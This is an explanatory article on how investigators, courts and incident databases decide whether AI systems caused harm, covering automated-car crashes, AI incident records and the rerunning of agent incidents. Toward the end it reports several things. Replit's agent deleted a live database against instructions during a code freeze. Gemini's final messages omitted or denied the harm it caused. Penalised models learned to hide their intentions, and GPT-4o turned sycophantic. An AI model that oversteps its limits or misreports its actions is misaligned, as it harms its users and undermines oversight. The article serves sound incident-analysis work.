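Humans would have had five crashes at the roadworks, so they would have avoided at least 15 of the AI's 20. The probability of causation for a crash at roadworks is therefore at least 75%. For a crash chosen at random from all 21, it is at least 15/21, or 71%, although the totals alone set no minimum. A system can therefore have an excellent overall record and still have caused most of its crashes.

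Analysts have to divide the data by something that doesn't depend on who is driving, such as the road or the weather. Dividing by type of crash doesn't work the same way, because the driver affects which type occurs. An AI that brakes abruptly may turn what would have been a frontal collision into a rear-end one. Knowing how the factors influence one another can tighten the bounds further, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a way to use such knowledge when it is incomplete.

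A reliable description of the crash itself can help more than crash rates. Teoh and colleagues judged from the descriptions that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they counted, was in five, and may have been in another five. So few of the crashes can have involved an obvious mistake by the software, but a car can be a but-for cause of a crash without being the main contributor.

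The companies also write these descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to classify them and checked the results against the separate record of where each car was hit. That record indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes this to how the companies worded their descriptions.

A reconstruction of the conflict is usually the most informative evidence, because it allows crash rates to be estimated for the specific circumstances rather than per trip. A collision is extremely rare per trip, but it may be likely once a child has stepped out five meters ahead of the car. If the AI would collide every time in exactly these circumstances, *p* is 1, and both bounds on the probability of causation become 1 − *q*, the chance that a human in the same position would have avoided the crash.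 This result doesn't require assuming that the AI never prevents harm. In Nuro's simulation of a vehicle changing lanes into its car, the modeled human had a 56% chance of avoiding the collision, so the probability of causation is 56% if Nuro's software would always have collided there.

Here *q* comes from a driver model, so its value depends on when the modeled human takes over. In Santa Monica, if every attentive driver who took over at 17 mph would have hit the girl, *q* is 1 and the probability of causation is zero. If the comparison starts earlier, and half of careful drivers would have slowed to 10 mph beside the line of vehicles and stopped in time, the probability is 50%. Nobody has measured how many drivers would have slowed down on that street.

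## How do investigators and courts decide when the comparison is missing?

Few incidents come with a driver model or crash rates for matching circumstances, so investigators and courts usually have to use simpler methods. They may look at which safeguard failed, apply a rule of thumb about attentive drivers, ask other professionals what they would have done, or rely on a legal rule about which side loses when the answer is unknown.

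### Probable cause in the Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo SUV, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

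| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The software detects the woman about 350 feet away but doesn't recognize her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve 243 feet from the crash site, where an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for a second |
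| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down toward it. The software paused for one second before it could brake hard, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

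The NTSB sums up an accident by naming a probable cause and a list of contributing factors. Here the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors were:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks
- its ineffective supervision of operators
- its lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails
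- the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing

The NTSB left the software's mistakes out of this statement, although Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The NTSB criticized the software elsewhere, but it reasoned that a system still in development will fail and that Uber needed other safeguards. In effect, the board judged each participant by the job they were supposed to do, and the operator was supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

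### What would have saved the pedestrian?

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped the car in time by braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. An operator who needed the 2 to 3 seconds that Exponent, in the Cruise case, allowed for reacting to an unexpected hazard at night would have braked too late.

But like Exponent's deadline, the NTSB's is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. At 44 mph, with the braking that police measured at the site, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so the operator could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking. That delay covers most of Exponent's range and supports the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

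Other changes could have saved the pedestrian. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and direction. In 17 of them, the car's braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

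Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a steady speed. Volvo also had an interest in a good result. However, when the British research center Thatcham Research repeated the conditions on a test track with a moving dummy, the same car model either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from six months later. The new version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This is weaker evidence of what good software would have done that night, because Uber had changed the software after learning what went wrong.

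Even the original software could have made the crash less severe by braking as hard as its design allowed when it first recognized the emergency. A rough calculation puts the impact speed in that case at about 20 mph, which the pedestrian would have been far more likely to survive.

The operator's inattention, the disabled Volvo system and the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path were therefore all probably but-for causes. The simulations can't explain why the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause. The human-factors website Visual Expert calls that choice highly surprising, since the NTSB accepts that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. The choice is easier to defend because the operator was streaming a show, which is a more deliberate lapse than a wandering mind. But if most people in that seat would eventually have become inattentive, naming the operator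 draws attention away from the decision to rely on a human operator.

### Visible for five seconds

In Tempe, the fact that an attentive person could have prevented the crash counted against the operator. NHTSA treated the same kind of fact as evidence against the system when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant human supervision.

As NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains, the agency reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 377 of them:

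- 165 because another vehicle was at fault
- 131 because the evidence was inconclusive
- 81 because Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash

In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators had enough data to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The last column of the table is a separate calculation for a car going 70 mph toward a stationary object and braking at 7 m/s².

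| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes | Time left to react and still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) | At least 7.8 seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) | 2.8 to 7.8 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) | Up to 2.8 seconds |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) | None |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, more than half. The calculation suggests that five seconds is a reasonable threshold, because even a driver who reacts fairly slowly could stop from highway speed in that time. Crashes where the hazard was visible for two to five seconds are much harder to judge without knowing the speed and the driver's likely reaction time. Where it was visible for less than two seconds, NHTSA claims only that an attentive driver could have made the crash less severe.

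The rule assumes that a driver who can see a hazard will also recognize the danger. But a stopped truck may be visible from far away before anyone can tell that it isn't moving. Waymo's NIEON model allows for this by measuring response time only from when evidence of danger appears. The emergency scenes that first prompted the investigation were easier to recognize because they often had flashing lights or warning signs. According to Fortune (2022), in the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact.

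A more serious limitation is that the rule compares Autopilot users with a driver who is always attentive. Investigators could identify the driver's response in 135 crashes, and in 82% of these the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact, so most of them clearly weren't paying attention. But people driving without Autopilot also look away from the road and hit things they could have seen, and NHTSA's counts include no matching group of such drivers. The counts therefore show that attentive humans would have avoided many of the crashes, but they don't show that Autopilot made people less attentive.

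NHTSA had other grounds for blaming the design. Many drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged, such as keeping their hands on the wheel, but still didn't react. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and found that it combined weak checks on the driver with unusually few limits on where people could use it. Autopilot also switched off its steering when a driver tried to adjust the wheel, which discouraged drivers from taking part. NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot.

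Ideally, NHTSA would also have compared crash rates, but Tesla didn't know about every crash. Its cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes.

The NTSB and NHTSA can both be right, because a system's design can cause the driver's inattention that then causes a crash. Carelessness could plausibly explain one driver's failure, but when many drivers fail in the same way, the explanation probably has more to do with what they have in common.

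### The substitution test

Safety investigators in aviation and other industries have a simple way to consider whether someone else would have failed too. Neil Johnston, a training captain at the Irish airline Aer Lingus, proposed it in 1995, according to *Consequences 7*, part of a guide to dealing with mistakes at work. As the psychologist James Reason (1997) describes it in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, investigators imagine replacing the person who made the error with someone from the same field who has similar qualifications and experience. They then ask whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, Johnston thought blaming the individual would only hide problems in the system.

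Reason includes the test in a series of questions about an unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences?
2. Had the person taken drugs or alcohol?
3. Was the person knowingly breaking safety rules, and were those rules workable?
4. Would a similar person have done the same?
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

These questions are about blame, and someone who passes the substitution test may still have caused the accident. The test helps investigators decide whether the remedy should address the person or their working conditions.

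The Tempe operator's case would probably not reach the fourth question, because she was breaking a rule against using a phone. Phone use could still have been a wider problem at Uber. The company rarely checked its videos of operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy. Nobody knows how many it would have caught by checking regularly. One could also argue that a rule requiring people to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours isn't workable, which would shift attention back to the company under Reason's third question.

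The answer also depends on how investigators word the test. Johnston asks what another person would probably have done. James Reason suggests also asking the person's peers whether they could be *sure* that they wouldn't have made a similar mistake, and few could honestly say yes. Vietnam Airlines has peers judge whether a different person *could* have made the same error. If one pilot in five would have made a particular mistake, a pilot who made it would fail Johnston's test but pass the airline's.

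Johnston's version of the test could use the same information as a reference driver model. If a model predicts that 80% of attentive drivers would have avoided a crash, the driver who crashed fails the test. Without a model, the test relies on people's opinions about themselves and their colleagues.

It is also unclear who counts as a peer of an AI system. A human driver has similar duties to a self-driving car but different senses and a different kind of experience. How the situation looked at the time therefore depends on whether we consider what the car's lidar detected or what a person would have seen.

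### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who answers these questions after an accident knows how it ended. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened. Outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result, even if the person who made it could not have known the result in advance.

Johnston's wording is meant to limit hindsight bias by focusing on how things looked at the time, but an investigator can't easily forget the outcome. If drivers were asked today whether they would have slowed down beside the line of vehicles in Santa Monica, they would know that a child was about to step out. Many would probably say yes, including some who drive past such lines every day without slowing.

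The Tempe crash shows how outcomes affect which lapses get attention. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her last look down before the collision lasted about five seconds. Nothing happened during the earlier, longer lapse, and there is no sign that anyone at Uber reviewed video of her driving before the crash.

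NTSB board member Bruce Landsberg wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable "except for the exact time and place". This could be hindsight, but some evidence supports him. Uber's training covered pedestrians outside crosswalks, and its operators said they routinely encountered them. Evidence from before an accident of what people expected is a better guide to what was foreseeable than impressions formed afterwards.

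Investigators could reduce both biases by showing peers a recording that stops before the accident, mixed with similar recordings in which nothing went wrong. The peers would say what they would do next without knowing which recording ended badly. This is easier with automated cars than with most human accidents because the cars record so much. It can't remove the problem entirely, since people who know they are being tested tend to be more alert.

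### A jury divides the fault

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the experts can't say what would have happened. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the experts agreed that they couldn't say, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

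The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists facts that helped each side. The driver, McGee, accepted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had been looking. Covering that distance at 62 mph takes 11 seconds, which would put the crash in the top row of NHTSA's table. He had also overridden Autopilot's 45-mph limit with the accelerator, and he knew that stopping at stop signs was his job.

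On the other side, the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but had not sounded an alarm or braked. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on this kind of road, although the manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. In three months, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for McGee's inattention, but he could often restore Autopilot by stopping the car, putting it in park and setting off again.

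The missing comparison was McGee driving the same road without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, accepted that it would be speculative to say he wouldn't have been using his phone without Autopilot. Another conceded that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs' experts instead argued that McGee had become complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do. That claim is hard to test because it depends on how months of using the system affected one man's habits.

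The possible effect of a warning is easier to estimate. According to the manual, the car's collision warning system monitors up to 525 feet ahead. An alarm at that distance would have given McGee almost six seconds to look up and brake. Whether the system should have sounded so early is a separate question about its design.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, Bloomberg Law reported in *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The $243 million consisted of about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to CBT News. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

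The 33% is Tesla's share of the blame, not the probability that a defect helped cause the crash. In an ordinary US civil case, jurors first decide whether a defect more likely than not helped cause the harm, and then divide responsibility among everyone who contributed. If this jury had thought there was only a 33% chance that the defect made a difference, Tesla should have won. The shares also have to add up to 100%, even though McGee's inattention and Tesla's design could both have been necessary for the crash.

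Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause. She refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, in a decision that became public in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in the summer. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

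A different jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in that case had been drinking and was one of the plaintiffs, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had no part in the driving. This may have made that jury more sympathetic, but it is irrelevant to what McGee would have done without Autopilot.

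Jurors may also judge an automated car more harshly than a human driver in the same position. In experiments by the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues, people judging crashes in which another vehicle was at fault held the company behind an automated car more liable than a human driver or the maker of a human-driven car. The researchers suggest that the automated car attracts more attention, so people think more about what it might have done differently. If that is right, people fill in the missing comparison by imagining a better AI more readily than a better human.

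### Changing who has to prove it

The person suing normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so they lose when nobody can establish what would have happened without the defect. A legal presumption can reverse that outcome by letting a court treat something as true unless the other side disproves it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, includes several presumptions of this kind, and it counts software as a product. A court has to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

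- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive covers only products that reach the market after it takes effect.

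These rules could matter a lot in cases involving AI, because the company usually has the logs and the means to rerun its software. If a robotaxi dragged someone along the road, as in the Cruise crash, a European court might well consider that an obvious malfunction. A case like Santa Monica would be harder for the claimant because the car braked promptly. The family would have to show that the car's approach speed was probably a defect before any presumption about cause could help them.

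US courts use presumptions too, but not always in the same way for products and people. In August 2026, a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded, preserving a presumption that the product was defective (Rabb, 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*). Another Florida panel ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose passenger was injured when the bike tipped over, ruling that the jury should not have been told it could infer negligence unless he proved otherwise (Law360, *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash*). The facts of the two cases are too different to compare directly, but replacing a human driver with software could change who has to prove what, even if the two would have driven identically.

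A presumption is a reasonable way to deal with a company that controls the evidence, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison. If a company loses because it kept poor logs or refused to disclose them, the judgment is weak evidence that a better system or a human would have avoided the harm.

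## What do AI incident databases record about cause?

The people who run AI incident databases usually have to decide from news reports whether an AI system played a part in a harm. Unlike a court, they can't order a company to hand over its logs. They make this decision for hundreds or thousands of events, many of which involve general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that people use for many different tasks.

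### Four collections of incidents

Human editors at the AI Incident Database gather public reports about an event and write a short summary of it. The database held about 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By March 2026 it had 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Its numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

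The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. The monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards around September 2026.

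The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to label records from the AI Incident Database (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It doesn't collect events of its own.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest collection, which covers AI agents and some autonomous machines. The researchers found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record cites a source and quotes it word for word. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

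### "Implicated" and "leads to"

Collections differ in how closely an AI system must be connected to an event for the event to be included. The MIT tracker takes its threshold from the AI Incident Database.

| Collection | Required connection to AI | Must harm have occurred? | Test of whether the AI made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An AI system "is implicated" | No, near harm also counts | A version of the but-for test |
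| OECD monitor | The "development, use or malfunction" of AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | None stated |
| Agent Incident Registry | An AI system acts, is the target of an attack, produces output that a person acts on, or undergoes a security test | No, but a separate label marks actual harm | None |

In practice, "implicated" is a more demanding standard than "leads to", though it may sound weaker. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the system must have played an important role in the chain of events, though not necessarily the main one. Editors are supposed to imagine the event without the system's action, output, omission or authority and ask, "would this specific harm probably have occurred in substantially the same way?" If so, the event doesn't belong in the database.

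The OECD's wording is broader. "Use" covers AI that worked exactly as its developer intended, and "indirectly" allows for a long chain of events between the AI and the harm. In one case on the OECD monitor, a misconfiguration at a company that sells AI face searches exposed more than 9 million facial images to the public. The AI Incident Database would probably exclude this event, because Atherton and McGregor rule out leaks from AI programs when ordinary access controls failed and no AI component caused the exposure.

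The guide's but-for test, like the one lawyers use, doesn't specify what takes the AI's place. The guide's definition of an AI system makes the test harder to apply, since the system can include human operators and an organization's procedures as well as software. In the Tempe crash, removing the whole system would remove both Uber's software and the operator, who was streaming a show. The crash would then not have happened, but that doesn't show whether the software or the operator made the difference.

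### A harm that a human would also have caused

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a bug. The agent runs the project's tests to check its work, and the tests erase the company's live database. The project's files contained no warning of this, and nine in ten experienced developers would have run the same tests.

For the AI Incident Database, the answer depends on what an editor imagines would have happened without the AI. The event passes the test if the editor imagines nobody working on the bug, since the data would then be safe, but fails if the editor imagines a developer doing the job, since the data would probably have been lost in the same way. Atherton and McGregor don't say which comparison to use, but their examples suggest the first. They write that a collision involving an automated driving system ordinarily counts as an incident, and don't tell editors to consider how a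 human would have driven.

The other collections would include the event more readily. The OECD would probably class it as an incident because the use of AI led to harm to property. Kumar and colleagues would record that the agent acted, that real harm followed and that no attacker was involved.

All these records would look the same even if only one developer in ten would have run the tests, so a reader couldn't tell whether most people would have made the same mistake or avoided it.

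The databases can still reasonably include both kinds of event. If they left out every harm that a human would also have caused, they would have to answer the hardest question, what a human would have done, before they could record anything. They might also leave out the Santa Monica crash, since Waymo argues that an attentive driver would have hit the girl too. But an entry is not a finding about cause, and Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" doesn't mean anyone has proved a technical defect.

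### What the cause labels record

Researchers have developed several sets of labels for the causes of incidents. The last column of the table shows how each set would probably apply to the erased database.

| Set of labels | What it records | The erased database |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical causes of failure | A technical cause marked "potential" |
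| MIT's causal labels | Entity, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Agent Incident Registry | Who or what acted | The agent acted |
| Wang and colleagues' root causes | Why the agent's action caused harm | Wrong target |

Goals, Methods and Failures, the most technical set, includes failure causes such as insufficient training data and changes in the data a system encounters after training. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential" depending on how strong the evidence is, and they can attach the passage they relied on. This is a good way to record uncertainty about what went wrong inside the system. But "potential" labels have no probability attached, and even a "known" technical failure may have made no difference to the outcome.

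MIT's labels are simpler. According to the AI Incident Database, they record the entity (human, AI or other), the intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and the timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that MIT's researchers designed these labels for risks in general rather than for incidents. Choosing one entity is difficult when a person and an AI both contributed, as in Tempe. The timing label adds very little information, because only 2% of incidents in the MIT tracker are labelled as before deployment. The intent label does help separate deliberate misuse from accidents, and about half of the incidents are labelled "intentional".

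In the Agent Incident Registry, the agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. The AI was a target in 69, a person acted on its output in 36, and someone only elicited a response from it in the other two. Kumar and colleagues marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter. Actual harm occurred in 33% of the records where the agent acted, and excluding the debatable ones only lowers this to 32%. In a single debatable record, though, it may be unclear whether a person or the AI took the harmful step.

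Wang and colleagues rebuild agent incidents to test their causes and assign each incident one root cause. If a report names several causes, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision. An agent that deletes the wrong database is therefore labeled "wrong target" even if its instructions were unclear. The rule makes labeling more consistent, but it draws attention toward the agent and away from the people who gave it the task.

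None of these sets requires a comparison with what a human would have done. The closest is "unchecked authority", a root cause that Wang and colleagues assigned to 27 of 199 incidents. It covers high-impact actions for which a human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope. Assigning it involves a comparison with the safeguards around a human worker, but not with the decisions the worker would have made.

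The labels are also incomplete. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records in the AI Incident Database contain only basic facts such as the date, the system and the people harmed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the database's sets of labels covers all of its incidents.

### How reliable are records based on news reports?

The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used AI agents to collect 253 reported incidents and check each record against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account, a security advisory or a statement from the victim.

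| Result of the check | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Not confirmed | 7 | 3% |

Most corrections changed a number, a date or the name of a model. Anyone who tries to reproduce an incident with the wrong model could reach the wrong conclusion about its cause. Some of the errors may have come from the AI agents that collected the reports rather than from journalists.

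The low number of contradictions is encouraging, though it only shows that the records match their sources. A company's account can be wrong about why its agent deleted something, and a victim may not know the reason. The sample also includes only agent incidents, so the error rate could differ for deepfakes or automated cars.

One of the two contradicted incidents involved a Swedish reality show. On October 14, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) covered a claim from the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of the new season. The claim was already disputed that day, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026). On October 19, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and concluded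 that a person deleted the season by mistake, that no AI was involved and that a backup had failed. TV4 isn't neutral, but it presumably had access to evidence that reporters lacked.

Some databases can handle a reversal like this better than others. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise a record when later reporting undermines it, and to reclassify or remove it if nothing still supports the AI's involvement. The OECD monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, so Priestley's article would probably have come too late. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. When articles about one event disagree, the monitor uses the most common classification, so several articles with the same mistake can override an accurate one.

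The Swedish case also illustrates a more basic limitation, which is that AI incident databases have to leave out harm caused by humans. If TV4 is right, a human caused the harm that the headlines blamed on an AI agent. Estimating how often people make such mistakes would require cases like this one. The databases also don't record exposure, such as how many times agents worked on similar files without deleting anything. Kumar and colleagues accept that for these reasons their registry can't be used to estimate failure rates or causal effects.

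A rising number of recorded incidents could reflect more harm per use, more use or more reporting, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They also warn that databases based on news overrepresent dramatic events and reports in English. When they searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 records covered two cases in total, while the 2025 records covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 12 records for 2025 described safety tests, and another three each combined many cases.

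### What companies have to report by law

Mandatory reports could provide information that journalists can't get. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" with almost the same causal wording as the OECD. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the incident or malfunction must directly or indirectly lead to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
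- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, the deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

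California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers only the developers of the most advanced models. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
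- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and applies from 2027.

These laws would miss many ordinary agent incidents. The erased database would not count under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and there was no catastrophic risk. In the EU, it would count only if the loss was serious and the Act covered the system or model. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU isn't required to combine or publish the reports it receives, and that the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure either. The public databases therefore gain little information from these laws.

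Some reporting rules, including California's new rules on system failures in test cars, require a company to judge the cause before it knows whether to report. NHTSA's crash-reporting order largely avoids this problem because it depends on whether the driving system was on around the time of the crash, not on whether it caused the crash. A similar rule for AI agents could require a report whenever a serious loss of data occurs during or shortly after an agent's session. This would produce more irrelevant reports, but it would also include incidents that the company wrongly blames on someone else.

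### Which logs would show what went wrong

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked that incident reports include the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". The EU had not yet described how to carry out such an analysis or what information to use.

Ezell and colleagues propose dividing the causes of agent incidents into three groups. The table uses these groups to sort several possible explanations for the erased database. A news report probably wouldn't include enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

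| Group | What it includes | Possible explanation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools | The standing instructions tell the agent to run every test without checking it first | Documentation of the system and access to it |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The tests have the password to the live database, and nothing warns the agent | The user's instructions, the project's files and details of the tools |
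| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent opens a file that contains a warning but overlooks it | A log of what the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions |

An incident can involve all three groups. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as the result of system and contextual factors. An agent might overlook a warning because its training rewarded speed, or because the warning was buried in a long file.

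The difference between a missing warning and an overlooked one matters most when comparing the agent with a human. A developer in the agent's position might well have run the tests too if there was no warning, but an attentive developer who had opened a file with a clear warning would have been more likely to stop. The logs therefore provide much of what investigators need for a substitution test. They don't show what a developer would have known from other sources, such as a colleague who had mentioned that the tests used the live database.

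Wang and colleagues found that reports in public databases rarely give the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Some of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep it and give it to investigators on request.

Investigators also have to be careful with an agent's own account. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide its intentions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A record of the commands the agent ran is much better evidence of what it did, though not necessarily of why it did it.

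Even a developer with complete records may not be able to identify the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI knew which training changes it had made, but it could only suggest that several of them, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. To test that explanation, it would have had to retrain the model without some of the changes.

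## Can an AI agent's incident be rerun to find its cause?

Many incidents involving AI agents depend on a single decision, such as whether to run a project's tests, and repeating a decision takes much less computing than retraining a model. Unlike a human driver, a model can be put back in the same situation as often as investigators like, with no memory of the previous outcome. But a model's choices vary from run to run, so one rerun proves little. Investigators need to compare how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause across many reruns.

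People outside the company can rebuild an incident from public reports. A company that kept the log can also use resampling, which means restarting the model partway through the real session, often after editing one detail.

### Turning the Replit report into an experiment

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr. The user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and the project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and no attacker was involved.

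Wang and colleagues treat a report like this as a causal claim with five parts. Their method, ROGUE-AI, turns the claim into an experiment.

| Part of the claim | In the Replit rebuild |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Surroundings | A software project under a code freeze |
| Hazard | Tests that use the live database |
| Action | Running the tests |
| Harm | The loss of live records |

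For any given model, the size of the hazard's effect is

Pr(harm | hazard) − Pr(harm | no hazard)

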